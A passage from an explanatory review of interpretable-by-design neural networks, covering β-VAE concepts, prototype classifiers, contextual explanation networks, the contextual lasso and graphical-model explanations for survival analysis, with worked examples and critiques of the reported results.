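Elbaghdadi and colleagues also tried to repair the concepts, in a version they call DiSENN, for "disentangled". It replaces the autoencoder with a β-VAE, a type of variational autoencoder. Where an ordinary autoencoder turns an image into one exact value per concept, a variational one gives each concept a mean and a spread, and the decoder has to rebuild the image from a random draw. The concept part of the loss becomes

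L_h = reconstruction error + β · D_KL(q(h | x) ‖ N(0, I))

Here q(h | x) is the distribution of concept values for image x. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D_KL, measures how far it is from N(0, I), in which the concepts are independent and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A larger β pushes the distribution closer to N(0, I); the sample settings use 4. The independence is meant to make each concept capture one way in which the images vary, such as width or slant.

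The β-VAE can also show a concept by raising its value from low to high in steps, holding the other concept values fixed, and decoding an image at each step. The reader sees a digit gradually widen or tilt. These images cover much more of the concept's range than a grid of top examples does.

The results were better but still mixed. In the explanation for a seven, one concept changed from a round blob into a seven and then into a diagonal stroke. It raised the score for seven and lowered the score for five, as one would expect. But two concepts in the same explanation still overlapped. Elbaghdadi and colleagues concluded that the design can't improve much further until methods for separating such factors improve.

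*Self-Explaining Neural Networks Revisited* used β-VAEs in two stages. A first encoder learns the style of the handwriting, such as its rotation. Its decoder also receives the digit's label, so the style values don't need to encode it. The concept encoder then has to capture only what the style values leave out. Accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10 was similar to the original design's. The concept values varied more smoothly, and images decoded from slightly altered values looked more like real digits, but diversity did not clearly improve. Much of what remains after removing style is the digit's identity, so this arrangement may also encourage label leakage.

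### Reading the contribution when a concept can be negative

The sign of a concept's value is particularly important with a β-VAE, because training pushes the values towards a distribution centred on zero. If training succeeds, about half of them are negative. Suppose a concept measures slant, with positive values for digits that lean right, and its coefficient for "seven" is 0.8. For an upright digit, with a value of 0, the concept contributes nothing. For a digit that leans left, with a value of −1.5, it contributes 0.8 × (−1.5) = −1.2, which counts against "seven". Someone who saw only the positive coefficient would wrongly conclude that the slant supported the prediction.

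Elbaghdadi and colleagues therefore insist on reading the product θ_i(x)h_i(x), called the contribution. The terms are easy to confuse because Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use "influence score" for the coefficient θ_i(x), while Marcinkevičs and Vogt use it for the product.

The size of a coefficient is just as hard to interpret alone, because it depends on the feature's unit, and a learnt concept has no natural unit. To know what would happen if the concept changed, the reader needs the coefficient together with the concept's scale and direction.

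### Prototypes

Building features from examples can also make them recognizable. A prototype is a typical case, and the feature is how closely the input resembles it. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola list the distance h_i(x) = ‖x − z_i‖ to a stored case z_i as one possible feature. This distance is never negative, but it grows as resemblance falls, so a positive coefficient raises the score more for images that are less like the prototype.

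Gautam, Boubekki and colleagues (2022), in *ProtoVAE*, use a similarity instead. If d is the distance between the encoded image and a prototype, the feature is

log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε))

where ε is between 0 and 1. The value is large when the image is close to the prototype and approaches 0 when it is far away. It can't be negative, so the coefficient and the contribution always have the same sign. Each class has five or ten prototypes, and a linear classifier with one fixed set of coefficients combines the similarities. An extra penalty keeps the prototypes of a class from becoming identical. The network can also decode each prototype into an image, so it doesn't have to use the nearest training examples as a substitute.

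The decoded prototypes for the digit 2 include some with a flat base and some with a rounded one. The CIFAR-10 prototypes are noticeably blurred. Prototypes are a reasonable choice when resemblance to a typical case is a good reason for the prediction. They are less useful when the reader needs to know which aspect of the image mattered, because high similarity to a prototype doesn't identify it.

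Gautam and colleagues compared several designs using the same encoder. The table gives average accuracy over four runs, in percent. ProtoPNet is an earlier design that uses patches of training images as its prototypes.

| | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | QuickDraw | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | 99.2 | 91.5 | 83.9 | 86.7 | 92.3 |
| Self-explaining network | 98.8 | 88.3 | 76.3 | 79.3 | 91.5 |
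| ProtoPNet | 94.7 | 85.4 | 67.8 | 58.7 | 88.6 |
| ProtoVAE | 99.4 | 91.9 | 84.6 | 87.5 | 92.2 |

The 2018 paper lacked this matched comparison for CIFAR-10, in which the self-explaining network scored 7.6 points below the black box. However, Gautam and colleagues adapted public code for that network. If it was the code in which the Amsterdam students suspected a bug, the network's figures may be too low. Either way, ProtoVAE's results suggest that readable features need not reduce accuracy on images of this kind.

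### Whether people can read the concepts

Researchers can check learnt concepts by comparing them with concepts that people have named. *Concept Activation Regions* (2022) did this for a self-explaining network with five concepts trained on MNIST. For each test image, it compared the coefficient of each learnt concept with a score for a human concept such as "loop". One learnt concept had a correlation of 0.71 with vertical lines, another 0.71 with horizontal lines, and a third 0.57 with loops. The other two did not match any of the human concepts well.

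These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. They are computed from the coefficients, not the concept values, so they show when the network gave weight to a concept rather than what the concept measured. The human labels also depended only on the digit, so every 8 counted as having a loop. A correlation with "loop" may therefore partly reflect how the coefficient varied between digits.

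The learned concepts matched human ones poorly on more complicated images. *C-SENN* (2022), a variant that trains its concepts to differ from one another, was tested on driving scenes in which people had labelled 21 features, such as a green light or good visibility. Its concepts overlapped little with each other, but they also correlated little with the human labels. The paper suggests that the network may have found more suitable concepts than the annotators did. Even if those concepts are better for prediction, that doesn't help someone who has to read the explanation.

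The most relevant experiment with people tested encoders without a classifier attached. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) gave participants one slider for each learnt dimension and asked them to turn one MNIST digit into another. With five dimensions and 15 participants per model, people completed 38% of the tasks with a plain autoencoder, 40% with an ordinary variational one, and about 62% with a β-TCVAE, a relative of the β-VAE that pushes harder for independent dimensions. They completed about 73% with a version that had also learnt from digit labels and had a separate control for the digit.

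In a smaller study with ten students who thought aloud, on average only 20% could name any dimension of the plain autoencoder. All of them could name at least one dimension of the β-TCVAE, but they often disagreed on the names. For one dimension, the suggestions included "add bottom left" and "3-5-6". This is consistent with the Amsterdam experience, where a better encoder helped but did not make every concept clear.

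Ross and colleagues also found a problem with grids of examples. In a task using artificial curves, participants saw examples with low, medium and high values of one dimension and had to classify a new curve. They were right 81% of the time when the dimension came from the plain autoencoder, but only 65% when it was one of the true factors that had generated the curves. Some participants said they had just matched the pictures by eye. The groups were small and the difference did not meet the study's strict threshold for significance, but it suggests that people can use a grid correctly without understanding the concept behind it.

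There appears to be no published experiment in which people used the explanations of either founding design. Al-Shedivat and colleagues cite human studies by Ribeiro and colleagues as evidence that sparse linear models are readable, but those studies tested LIME. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola judged the readability of their learnt concepts by inspecting examples themselves. *Q-SENN* (2023), a later variant, acknowledges that experiments with people are still needed to measure how readable its explanations are.

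A suitable test already exists for post-hoc explanations. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) asked participants to identify concepts in an image and then use a linear formula of 8, 16 or 32 concepts to guess a model's prediction. Other explanations in the study showed ten example images instead of a formula. In a self-explaining network, the formula would produce the prediction, so a wrong guess would usually mean that the participant had misjudged the concepts.

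## Blending explanations from a shared dictionary

In contextual explanation networks, the designer supplies the attributes, so the network doesn't have to learn concepts. Al-Shedivat and colleagues also restrict the coefficients the network can produce. In their main version, the network builds every explanation from a small shared collection of linear models, called the dictionary, so a reader can study the whole collection as well as the explanation for one case.

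### The probability model

Al-Shedivat and colleagues write the network as a probability model. Let c be the context, x the attributes and θ the coefficients of the small readable model, including its offset. The probability of an outcome Y is then

P(Y | x, c) = ∫ P(Y | x, θ) P(θ | c) dθ

An opaque network computes P(θ | c), the probability that explanation θ is the valid one in context c. P(Y | x, θ) is the prediction of the small model, for example a logistic regression. The integral averages the predictions of all possible explanations, weighted by their probability. Since c appears only in P(θ | c), the context can affect the outcome only by changing the explanation.

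The model keeps context and attributes separate because context, such as satellite images, carries a great deal of information, while attributes, such as survey answers, are readable. This separation also allows the coefficients to be true local effects. However, within one context, the score is linear in the attributes. If the effect of debt depends on income, and the generator network sees neither, no choice of coefficients can express that dependence.

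There is no general rule for dividing features between attributes and context. In *The Contextual Lasso*, Thompson, Dezfouli and Kohn (2023) advise using a feature as an attribute if the reader needs to know its exact effect. They advise putting a feature in the context if it is of secondary interest or seems to change the effects of other features.

Averaging over every possible explanation would be slow and the result hard to read. Al-Shedivat and colleagues therefore mostly use a deterministic encoder, a generator network that outputs a single set of coefficients φ(c) and assigns all the probability to it. The integral over explanations then reduces to P(Y | x, φ(c)), which takes a single forward pass to compute.

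### The dictionary, step by step

A deterministic encoder that can output any coefficients has two drawbacks, according to Al-Shedivat and colleagues. It may produce unstable models that fit the noise in a few training cases. And an analyst can't tell from thousands of separate explanations which patterns hold across the data.

The dictionary addresses both. It contains K linear models, θ_1 to θ_K, which are the same for every case. The generator network reads the context and outputs K attention weights, α_1(c) to α_K(c), which are never negative and sum to one. The explanation is the weighted average of the entries:

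θ(c) = α_1(c) θ_1 + α_2(c) θ_2 + … + α_K(c) θ_K

The model then applies θ(c) to the attributes as a linear formula. Training adjusts the generator network and the dictionary together, and an L1 penalty pushes the coefficients in each dictionary entry towards zero.

Suppose the bank uses three attributes: income, debt and years in the current job. The generator network reads only a description of the applicant's district. The dictionary has two entries, one that relies mainly on income and one that relies on debt and years in the current job. For one applicant's district, the network gives the first entry a weight of 0.25 and the second 0.75.

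| | Value | Income entry | Tenure entry | Blend | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 4 | 1.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Debt | 2 | −0.2 | −1.0 | −0.8 | −1.6 |
| Years in job | 5 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Offset | | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Score (logit) | | 5.0 | −1.0 | | 0.5 |

The coefficient for debt, for example, is 0.25 × (−0.2) + 0.75 × (−1.0) = −0.8. The blended score of 0.5 gives a repayment probability of 62%, so the bank approves the loan.

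### Blending models or blending predictions

A mixture of experts could use the same two entries and weights, but it would average their predictions instead of their coefficients. Scores of 5.0 and −1.0 correspond to probabilities of 99.3% and 26.9%. Their weighted average is 0.25 × 99.3% + 0.75 × 26.9% = 45%, so the bank refuses the loan. The two methods disagree because the curve that turns logits into probabilities flattens near 100%, which reduces the effect of the income entry's high score once it is converted to a probability.

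In the probability model, the mixture is the case where P(θ | c) is spread over K separate explanations, so no single table of contributions adds up to the score. To explain the refusal, an analyst can instead compute P(θ | ŷ, x, c), the probability that each entry was responsible for the decision ŷ. This is proportional to the entry's weight times the probability that the entry gave to the decision. Here the tenure entry gets 0.75 × 0.731 and the income entry gets 0.25 × 0.007, so the probability that the tenure entry was responsible is 99.7%. The result is clear, but it is a different kind of explanation from a list of contributions. If the network puts all its weight on one entry, the two methods agree.

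### What the dictionary gains and what it costs

A shared dictionary restricts the explanations considerably. With 65 attributes and an offset, an unrestricted generator network chooses 66 numbers for every case, while one that blends 16 dictionary entries chooses 16 weights, of which only 15 are free because they must sum to one. Each coefficient must also lie between the lowest and highest values in the dictionary for that attribute.

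The dictionary size, K, determines how flexible the model is. With K = 1, every case gets the same formula and the network is an ordinary linear model. Al-Shedivat and colleagues found that as K grows, the model becomes as flexible as a deep network. They didn't need to find the exact size, because with a small L1 penalty, even models with very large dictionaries did not overfit. These models used a few entries and shrank the rest to zero.

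Sparse entries do not guarantee a sparse explanation. Each entry in the bank's dictionary ignores one attribute, but the blend uses all three. Thompson and colleagues criticize the design because it penalizes the entries but does nothing to encourage the network to combine them into a short explanation.

The predictions also don't always determine the entries. Suppose the income entry's weight stays between 0.25 and 0.75 in every district. We could then replace the two entries with the blends at those extremes and rescale the weights without changing any prediction. An analyst who reads the entries as the two patterns in the data would draw different conclusions from each dictionary. This ambiguity matters less when the network uses entries one at a time. We also still can't see why the network assigned those weights, a limitation that Al-Shedivat and colleagues acknowledge.

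### Poverty in Uganda

The study of poverty in Uganda best illustrates the design. The dataset is small, with 500 clusters of households for training and 142 for testing. The context is a set of satellite images, each 400 by 400 pixels, and the attributes are the survey answers. An image network that other researchers had trained to predict the brightness of lights at night turns the images into 4,096 numbers. Al-Shedivat and colleagues kept that network fixed and trained only a small layer on top of it and a dictionary of 16 entries.

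The network used only two of the 16 entries, and it usually selected one instead of blending them. It tended to select one for urban areas and the other for rural ones. On the map, the urban entry clustered around the major cities, where nighttime lights are also brighter. The two entries gave quite different weights to the reliability of the water source and the share of houses with walls of unburnt brick. In an earlier workshop paper, Al-Shedivat and colleagues used a dictionary of 32 entries, and the network again used only two, so the number used doesn't seem to depend on the size of the dictionary.

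The table compares the models. AUC is the AUROC described earlier, in percent.

| | Accuracy (%) | AUC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on the images | 62.5 | 68.1 |
| Logistic regression on the survey | 75.7 | 82.2 |
| Ordinary network on both | 77.4 | 78.7 |
| Mixture of experts | 77.9 | 85.4 |
| Contextual explanation network | 81.5 | 84.2 |

The accuracy lead over the mixture of experts is 3.6 points, or about five of the 142 test clusters. With so few cases, an accuracy near 80% has a standard error of more than three points, and the mixture has the higher AUC. An appendix mentions five-fold cross-validation, which would extend the comparison to all 642 clusters and make the gap about 23 of them, but the paper reports no margin of error. The study is therefore weak evidence that blending models predicts better than blending predictions, but stronger evidence that combining images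 with survey answers predicts better than using either alone.

The survey already marks each cluster as urban or rural, so an analyst could have built a simpler model by fitting one logistic regression to each group. The comparison doesn't include that model, and without it we can't tell how much the satellite images added beyond those labels. Al-Shedivat and colleagues did check that the choice of dictionary entry didn't reveal the answer by itself.

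The workshop paper also describes a version that keeps some of the uncertainty in P(θ | c) by learning a probability distribution over the attention weights. This version reached 83.4% accuracy, higher than any figure in the table. The final paper omits this result and leaves such encoders to future work.

### Film reviews, digits and photographs

For IMDB film reviews, the generator network reads the full text, and the dictionary's models use either word counts or topics. The design misclassified 5.92% of the 25,000 test reviews using word counts and 6.25% using topics. The best earlier result in the comparison was 5.94%, or about five more errors than the word-count version, from a method that had also trained on 50,000 unlabelled reviews. All the rival methods date from 2017 or before, when few researchers used large pretrained language models to classify text, so these figures are weak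 evidence of how the design would compare today.

It is also unclear how much the explanations themselves contributed. In the workshop paper, an ordinary network with the same kind of text reader had an error of 13.2%, while the contextual explanation network had 6.9% with words and 7.8% with topics. But the paper also cites an error of 8.1% for a similar ordinary network from other researchers, so its own baseline was probably weak.

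Al-Shedivat and colleagues print the whole dictionary of the topic version, which has 16 entries and 50 topics, although their main text mentions 100 topics. Some patterns make sense. One entry counts family and children's topics in a film's favour and sex and violence against it, and another does the reverse. Genre topics got weights near zero for almost all test reviews, which suggests that the model has no general bias for or against a genre.

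The printed dictionary also shows how hard such dictionaries can be to read. The first entry gives non-zero weights to 25 of the 50 topics. A topic led by the words "script", "characters", "acting", "bad" and "plot" counts against the film in most of the entries that use it, but in its favour in two. A reader can't tell whether that is a flaw without knowing when the network uses those two entries. Weights averaged over the test reviews would help more than the dictionary alone. The version with word counts is larger still, with 32 entries for 5,000 words, or 160,000 coefficients before the penalty removes any.

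On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, the blended models matched ordinary networks and beat the mixtures of experts. The table gives errors in percent.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.75 | 9.4 |
| Mixture of experts, pixels | 1.23 | 13.0 |
| Mixture of experts, HOG | 1.10 | 11.7 |
| Contextual explanation network, pixels | 0.76 | 9.6 |
| Contextual explanation network, HOG | 0.73 | 9.2 |

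These comparisons are more convincing than the one from Uganda because each test set has 10,000 images and the figures are averages over five runs. However, they cover only two datasets, both old and easy.

The attention weights were useful for spotting possible mistakes. On MNIST, different entries captured different ways of writing a 0. The network usually put nearly all its weight on one entry when it was right and confident, but often spread the weight over several when it was wrong. A bank could use spread-out weights as a signal to send an application to a human reviewer.

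Al-Shedivat and colleagues also trained on small parts of the data, from 1% to 20% of MNIST and from 2% to 40% of the reviews. The contextual explanation networks needed far fewer examples than ordinary networks to come close to their best accuracy, and they trained faster. The researchers credit the explanations, which limit what the model can learn, but hand-made features may also have helped. The contextual explanation networks received these features along with the context, while the ordinary networks received only the context. Such features are especially helpful when data are scarce. On MNIST, HOG features alone give a plain linear model an error of 2.98%. Giving the ordinary networks the same features would have separated the two causes.

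### The contextual lasso: short explanations by construction

Thompson and colleagues drop the dictionary and control the length of the generated explanation directly. The lasso is a standard form of linear regression that limits the sum of the absolute coefficients, which sets many of them to exactly zero. The contextual lasso limits the average of that sum over all training cases:

(1/n) Σ ‖β(c_i)‖_1 ≤ λ

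Here β(c_i) is the set of coefficients for case i, n is the number of cases and λ is the limit. One case can therefore have many terms and another none.

A generator network first outputs ordinary, non-zero coefficients. A projection layer then finds the closest coefficients that respect the limit. It does this by subtracting one threshold t from the size of every coefficient and setting to zero any that are smaller than t:

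β_j = sign(η_j) · max(|η_j| − t, 0)

where η_j is the network's original output for feature j. With a threshold of 0.35, the bank's blended coefficients of 0.4, −0.8 and 0.3 would become 0.05, −0.45 and 0. Job tenure disappears from the explanation, but the other two coefficients also shrink, and income's almost vanishes. Thompson and colleagues offer an optional correction that undoes some of this shrinkage. During training the layer computes t from the data, and afterwards t stays fixed for new cases.

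In one example, the model predicts the price per square metre of a property in Beijing, with the property's location as the context. In the inner city, where older buildings typically have no lift, a higher floor lowers the predicted price and the lift variable drops out of the explanation. Farther out, the floor hardly affects the prediction.

A larger test used 19,375 energy readings from a house in Belgium. The context was the time of day, day of the week and month, and the attributes were 25 measurements such as room temperatures. The loss is relative to a model that always predicts the same value, and lower is better.

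| | Relative loss | Average number of features |
|---|---|---|
| Lasso | 0.690 | 11.6 |
| Deep network | 0.433 | 25 |
| Generated coefficients without the projection | 0.387 | 25 |
| Contextual lasso | 0.356 | 2.8 |

Explanations with no features pull down the average of 2.8. Between 10 pm and 6 am, the typical explanation had none, so the prediction came entirely from the offset, which depends on the time. Relying on the offset alone may well be right for a house where everyone is asleep, but an explanation with no features is short without being informative.

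The most striking result came from voice recordings of 42 people with Parkinson's disease. With age and sex as the context, the contextual lasso predicted the disease's progression with a relative loss of 0.113, against 0.263 for the next best method, and used an average of only 1.6 of the 16 vocal characteristics. But Thompson and colleagues split the 5,875 recordings at random, so recordings of the same person were almost certainly in both the training and the test data. Age and sex come close to identifying an individual among 42 people, so the generator network may have learnt to recognize patients. If so, it would do much worse on someone new.

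Experiments with artificial data support some form of restriction. With few training cases, the version without the projection sometimes predicted so badly that Thompson and colleagues left it off their plots. With many cases, it predicted nearly as well as the contextual lasso but used every feature. They did not test a network with a dictionary, so their criticism of blended explanations is based on reasoning rather than a direct comparison.

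### Contextualized policy recovery: coefficients that follow a patient's history

Deuschel, Ellington and colleagues (2024) apply the same probability model to doctors' decisions in *Contextualized Policy Recovery*. They want to recover a policy, a rule that links what a doctor observes to what the doctor does. The context is everything that happened up to the previous visit, and a recurrent network, which processes a sequence step by step, turns it into coefficients. The attributes are the current measurements. The model uses only a lasso penalty on the coefficients, with no dictionary. Because the recurrent network doesn't receive the current measurements, the coefficients are true local effects.

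Contextualized policy recovery predicted whether doctors would prescribe antibiotics to 4,195 intensive-care patients, using seven measurements such as temperature and white blood cell count. It reached an AUROC of 0.82, close to the 0.83 and 0.84 of two black-box recurrent networks. Logistic regression on its own reached 0.57. POETREE, an earlier readable method based on decision trees, reached 0.68 in its developers' own tests, which included one more measurement.

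The coefficients fell into groups that depended mainly on whether the patient had received antibiotics the day before. If so, the offset was positive and treatment was likely to continue. Deuschel and colleagues note that this matches medical protocols, which rarely recommend less than five days of antibiotics. High creatinine, a possible sign of kidney damage from the drugs, made continuing less likely.

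Much of the gain over logistic regression may therefore come from the previous prescription, which reaches the prediction through the offset and doesn't appear in the table of current measurements. Deuschel and colleagues built a second version for readers who need the history too. It replaces the offset with a running sum of contributions from earlier visits, so that every past measurement and treatment has its own term. Its AUROC was 0.80 or 0.79, depending on the type of recurrent network. That is only slightly lower than the first version's, and the explanation is much more complete, although the coefficients in the sum still come from an opaque network.

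Simple models sometimes do almost as well. In predicting whether doctors would order a brain scan for patients with possible dementia, contextualized policy recovery and the black-box networks all scored about 0.72, while a separate logistic regression for each combination of the few context values scored 0.71. Contextualized policy recovery had almost no advantage over this baseline, and the Ugandan study did not include one like it. Separate regressions become impractical when the context is continuous or has many parts. When Deuschel and colleagues added age and gender to the context, their method's score rose to 0.763.

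They also ran a simulation in which they knew the true coefficients. The generated coefficients matched the true ones better than slopes computed afterwards from a black-box recurrent network did. The simulated decisions followed a linear rule whose coefficients depend on the past, which is exactly the form the method assumes, so the result shows how the method performs when that assumption holds.

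### Successors in 2025 and 2026

Members of the same research group have since used context to generate networks of relationships instead of regression coefficients. Ellington, Lengerich and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to estimate sample-specific transcriptional networks for 7,000 tumors*, estimated a separate gene regulatory network for each tumour.

*Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (2026) returns to a small set of shared formulas. A concept bottleneck model first predicts human-named concepts and then predicts the answer from them, usually with one fixed formula. The 2026 design has M linear formulas and chooses one for each input. Weights that are zero in the chosen formula therefore stay zero, whereas blending several formulas could make them nonzero.

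Restricting the model helps most when the network is small. In *Neural Network Models for Contextual Regression*, Kiatsupaibul and Chansiripas (2026) give the example of pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen from light sent through the skin. A standard device uses one regression for all skin shades and is less accurate on darker skin, so the shade could serve as the context. Using simulated data with three contexts, they tested a network in which one part finds the context and another does the regression. With 37 parameters, it had a lower average error than an ordinary network of the same size, but an ordinary network with 67 parameters did better than both.

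The review *Context-Adaptive Inference* groups all these designs with the varying-coefficient models of the 1990s. Yao, Jia and colleagues (2026) prove that, with squared error and fixed features, generating coefficients from a context is equivalent to a form of ridge regression on attributes and context features combined. In that setting, the hybrid is a regression with interaction terms, such as income multiplied by a property of the district. Yao and colleagues also suggest using the pattern of missing measurements as context. A hospital that records only laboratory results would then get different coefficients from one that also records vital signs.

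For the older methods with smooth coefficients, statisticians have worked out how fast the estimates converge to the true values and how to compute confidence intervals for them. Yao and colleagues write that when a neural network generates the coefficients, researchers only partly understand whether the data determine them and how well they generalize to new cases.

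## Using graphical models as explanations

A linear formula gives one score, which is enough to predict whether an applicant will repay. But a bank may also want to know in which months the applicant will pay late, and a hospital may want to know how long a patient will live. These answers have several parts that depend on one another. For example, someone who pays late in March is more likely to pay late in April. For these cases, Al-Shedivat and colleagues have the generator network output the coefficients of a small graphical model, which predicts all the parts together.

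### Graphical models and conditional random fields

A graphical model is a diagram with a probability formula attached. Each variable is a point, and a line joins two variables that depend on each other directly. Two variables without a line between them may still be related, but only through other variables. If the values of those other variables are known, knowing one of the two gives no further information about the other.

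A conditional random field is a graphical model of several outputs, given some inputs. It adds up a total score for every possible combination of outputs and turns the scores into probabilities:

P(y | x, θ) = exp(Σ_a Σ_k θ_ak f_ak(x_a, y_a)) / Z(x)

The index a runs over small groups of linked variables, f_ak are simple features of each group, and θ_ak are their coefficients. Z(x) is the sum of the exponentials over all combinations, so the probabilities add up to 1. With a single yes-or-no output, the formula is logistic regression.

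Suppose the bank predicts whether an applicant will pay late in March and in April. For one applicant, each late payment adds −1.0 to the score, and the link between the months adds 1.5 if both are late.

| March | April | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| On time | On time | 0 | 42.7% |
| Late | On time | −1.0 | 15.7% |
| On time | Late | −1.0 | 15.7% |
| Late | Late | −0.5 | 25.9% |

The applicant has a 41.6% chance of paying late in each month. Two separate logistic regressions that gave the same monthly chance would put the chance of two late payments at 17.3%, below the 25.9% in the table. The random field also gives a 62% chance of a late April payment after a late March one, but only 27% after an on-time one. In a contextual explanation network, the generator network can supply all these coefficients for each applicant, so the reader sees how strongly the model links the two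 months.

### Survival as a run of zeros and ones

Al-Shedivat and colleagues used random fields to predict how long intensive-care patients would live. They started from a model that Yu and colleagues proposed in 2011. It divides time into m intervals and labels each one 0 if the patient is alive at its end and 1 if not. Every possible history is then a run of zeros followed by a run of ones, and either run may be empty. Because a dead patient can't come back to life, the model gives any step from 1 to 0 a score of minus infinity, so a sequence containing one has a probability of zero.

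With three intervals there are eight sequences of zeros and ones, but only four are possible histories. The score for interval t, written s_t, is a linear function of the patient's attributes, with separate coefficients for each interval. The score of a sequence is the sum of s_t over the intervals labelled 1. The model can also learn scores for the permitted steps between labels, but this example leaves them at zero. If the three interval scores are −1.5, −0.5 and 0.5, the four histories have the following probabilities.

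| Sequence | Meaning | Score | e^score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 1 1 | Dies in interval 1 | −1.5 | 0.223 | 5.8% |
| 0 1 1 | Dies in interval 2 | 0 | 1.000 | 25.8% |
| 0 0 1 | Dies in interval 3 | 0.5 | 1.649 | 42.6% |
| 0 0 0 | Survives all three | 0 | 1.000 | 25.8% |

The patient's chance of being alive is therefore 94.2% after the first interval, 68.4% after the second and 25.8% after the third.

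Many patients in medical studies are censored, meaning researchers lose track of them while they are still alive. Dropping these patients would bias the model towards early deaths, because long survivors are more likely to be censored. The random field can instead use what the hospital knows about them. If a patient was alive at the end of the first interval and then left the study, three of the four sequences remain possible, and their total probability is 94.2%. Training raises this total for censored patients and the probability of the observed sequence for patients who died.

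Yu and colleagues' model uses one set of coefficients per interval for all patients, while Al-Shedivat and colleagues generate a separate set for each patient and interval. A recurrent network reads the context and steps through the intervals, blending 16 dictionary entries at each step to produce the coefficients. Training also penalizes changes in the coefficients from one interval to the next. Deuschel and colleagues later used the same type of network for prescriptions.

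These coefficients are harder to read than those of a single formula. If s_2 rises by 1 and the other scores stay the same, the logit of dying by the end of the second interval also rises by 1. In the example, the probability goes from 32% to 56%. But an attribute usually has a coefficient in every interval, and the effects add up. An attribute with a value of 1 and a coefficient of 0.05 in each of 156 weekly intervals would look unimportant on a chart of weekly coefficients. Yet its contributions to the sequence for death in the first week would total 7.8, which multiplies the odds of that outcome, relative to surviving all three years, by about 2,400.

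### The two hospital studies

SUPPORT2 contains 9,105 patient records. Al-Shedivat and colleagues selected 50 variables, used them as both context and attributes, and divided a three-year timeline into 156 weeks. The other dataset, from the PhysioNet 2012 challenge, has 4,000 records of 37 measurements taken over 48 hours. For this dataset, they used the whole time series as context, the last available values as attributes, and a 60-day timeline.

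The comparison includes two classical methods. The Cox model assumes each feature multiplies the risk of death by a constant factor, and the Aalen model lets each feature add to the risk by an amount that may change over time. The plain random field uses the same coefficients for every patient. The neural random field applies its coefficients to the hidden outputs of a neural network, so nobody can interpret them in terms of the original measurements.

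The first three columns give the percentage of patients whose survival the model predicted correctly at the times when 25%, 50% and 75% of patients had died or left the study. The last column gives the relative error in the predicted time of death for patients who died. All figures are averages over five-fold cross-validation.

| SUPPORT2 | 25% | 50% | 75% | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cox | 84.1 | 73.7 | 47.6 | 0.90 |
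| Aalen | 87.1 | 66.2 | 45.8 | 0.98 |
| Plain random field | 84.4 | 89.3 | 79.2 | 0.59 |
| Neural random field | 87.7 | 89.6 | 80.1 | 0.62 |
| Contextual explanation network | 85.5 | 90.8 | 81.9 | 0.56 |

| PhysioNet 2012 | 25% | 50% | 75% | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cox | 93.0 | 69.6 | 49.1 | 0.24 |
| Aalen | 93.3 | 78.7 | 57.1 | 0.31 |
| Plain random field | 93.2 | 85.1 | 65.6 | 0.14 |
| Neural random field | 93.9 | 86.3 | 68.1 | 0.11 |
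| Contextual explanation network | 94.8 | 87.5 | 70.1 | 0.09 |

The contextual explanation network did best on every measure except early accuracy on SUPPORT2, where the neural random field and the Aalen model were ahead. But most of the improvement at the two later times came from the random field. On SUPPORT2, replacing the better classical model with a plain random field raised accuracy at the last time point by 31.6 points, and generating coefficients for each patient added another 2.7. On PhysioNet, the two steps added 8.5 and 4.5 points. A hospital could reasonably give up the last few points of accuracy and use a plain random field, which has only one set of charts to study.

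The generated explanations are also large. With 50 attributes and 156 weeks, each patient has 7,800 coefficients, so the researchers chart only the most influential attributes over time. The coefficients may not be local effects, because in both studies the generator network and the explanation use the same measurements.

### The variable that gave away the answer

One of these charts revealed an error in the data. Al-Shedivat and colleagues had at first included a SUPPORT2 variable that records whether the patient died in hospital, and they removed it after noticing it in the chart. An unreadable model would have gained accuracy from the same variable without showing the source. A plain random field or a Cox model would probably have exposed the error too, since their coefficients also belong to named variables.

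The published charts suggest that the researchers did not remove every such variable. Among the most influential are a sickness score at month two and whether the patient was then in a coma or on a breathing tube. These values are not known when a patient enters hospital, and only patients who survive to month two have them. The SUPPORT2 figures are therefore probably higher than a real forecast would achieve, although every model in the comparison had the same variables. The explanations showed that the model used these variables, but a reader still had to know when the hospital collected them to see the problem.

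### What the generator network can't add

A powerful generator network can't make up for every restriction in the explanation. Al-Shedivat and colleagues' Proposition 1 concerns the independence assumptions, meaning the lines missing from the diagram. It has two conditions:

- Given the context, the coefficients are independent of one another: P(θ | c) = Π_j P(θ_j | c).
- The explanation P(Y | x, θ) splits into factors according to some graph G.

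Then the whole model, P(Y | x, c), also factorizes according to G. If the generator network outputs a single set of coefficients, the whole model is the explanation with those coefficients filled in, so any edge missing from the explanation's graph is also missing from the whole model's graph.

If the bank left out the link between March and April, for example, the predicted chance that a given applicant pays late in both months would still be the product of the two monthly chances, however large the generator network was. The proposition does not cover models with only one output, because they have no links between outputs.

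Mixtures of experts don't always meet the first condition, although Al-Shedivat and colleagues write that they do. Suppose two experts have equal weight and each treats the months as independent. One gives a 90% chance of a late payment in each month and the other gives 10%. Averaging their predictions gives a 50% chance of a late payment in each month and a 41% chance of late payments in both. If the months were independent, the chance of both would be 25%. The two outputs are linked because both depend on which expert is chosen. Blending the experts' coefficients into a single model doesn't create such a link.

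In survival analysis the restriction doesn't limit which distributions the model can represent, provided every possible history has a non-zero probability. The labels can only change once, from 0 to 1, so a chain with a separate score for each interval is enough. The restriction matters more for outputs such as the activity of many genes, where nobody knows beforehand which variables depend on each other. Al-Shedivat and colleagues acknowledge that all their explanations share one graph. Other researchers have since used generated coefficients to discover the graph.

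### Reading Granger-causal graphs from coefficients

Researchers in economics and neuroscience often record several time series and ask which ones influence which. A common test is Granger causality. Series j Granger-causes series i if the past of j helps predict i even when the pasts of all the other series are available. Because this definition concerns only prediction, a hidden common cause can make j Granger-cause i even if j has no direct influence on i.

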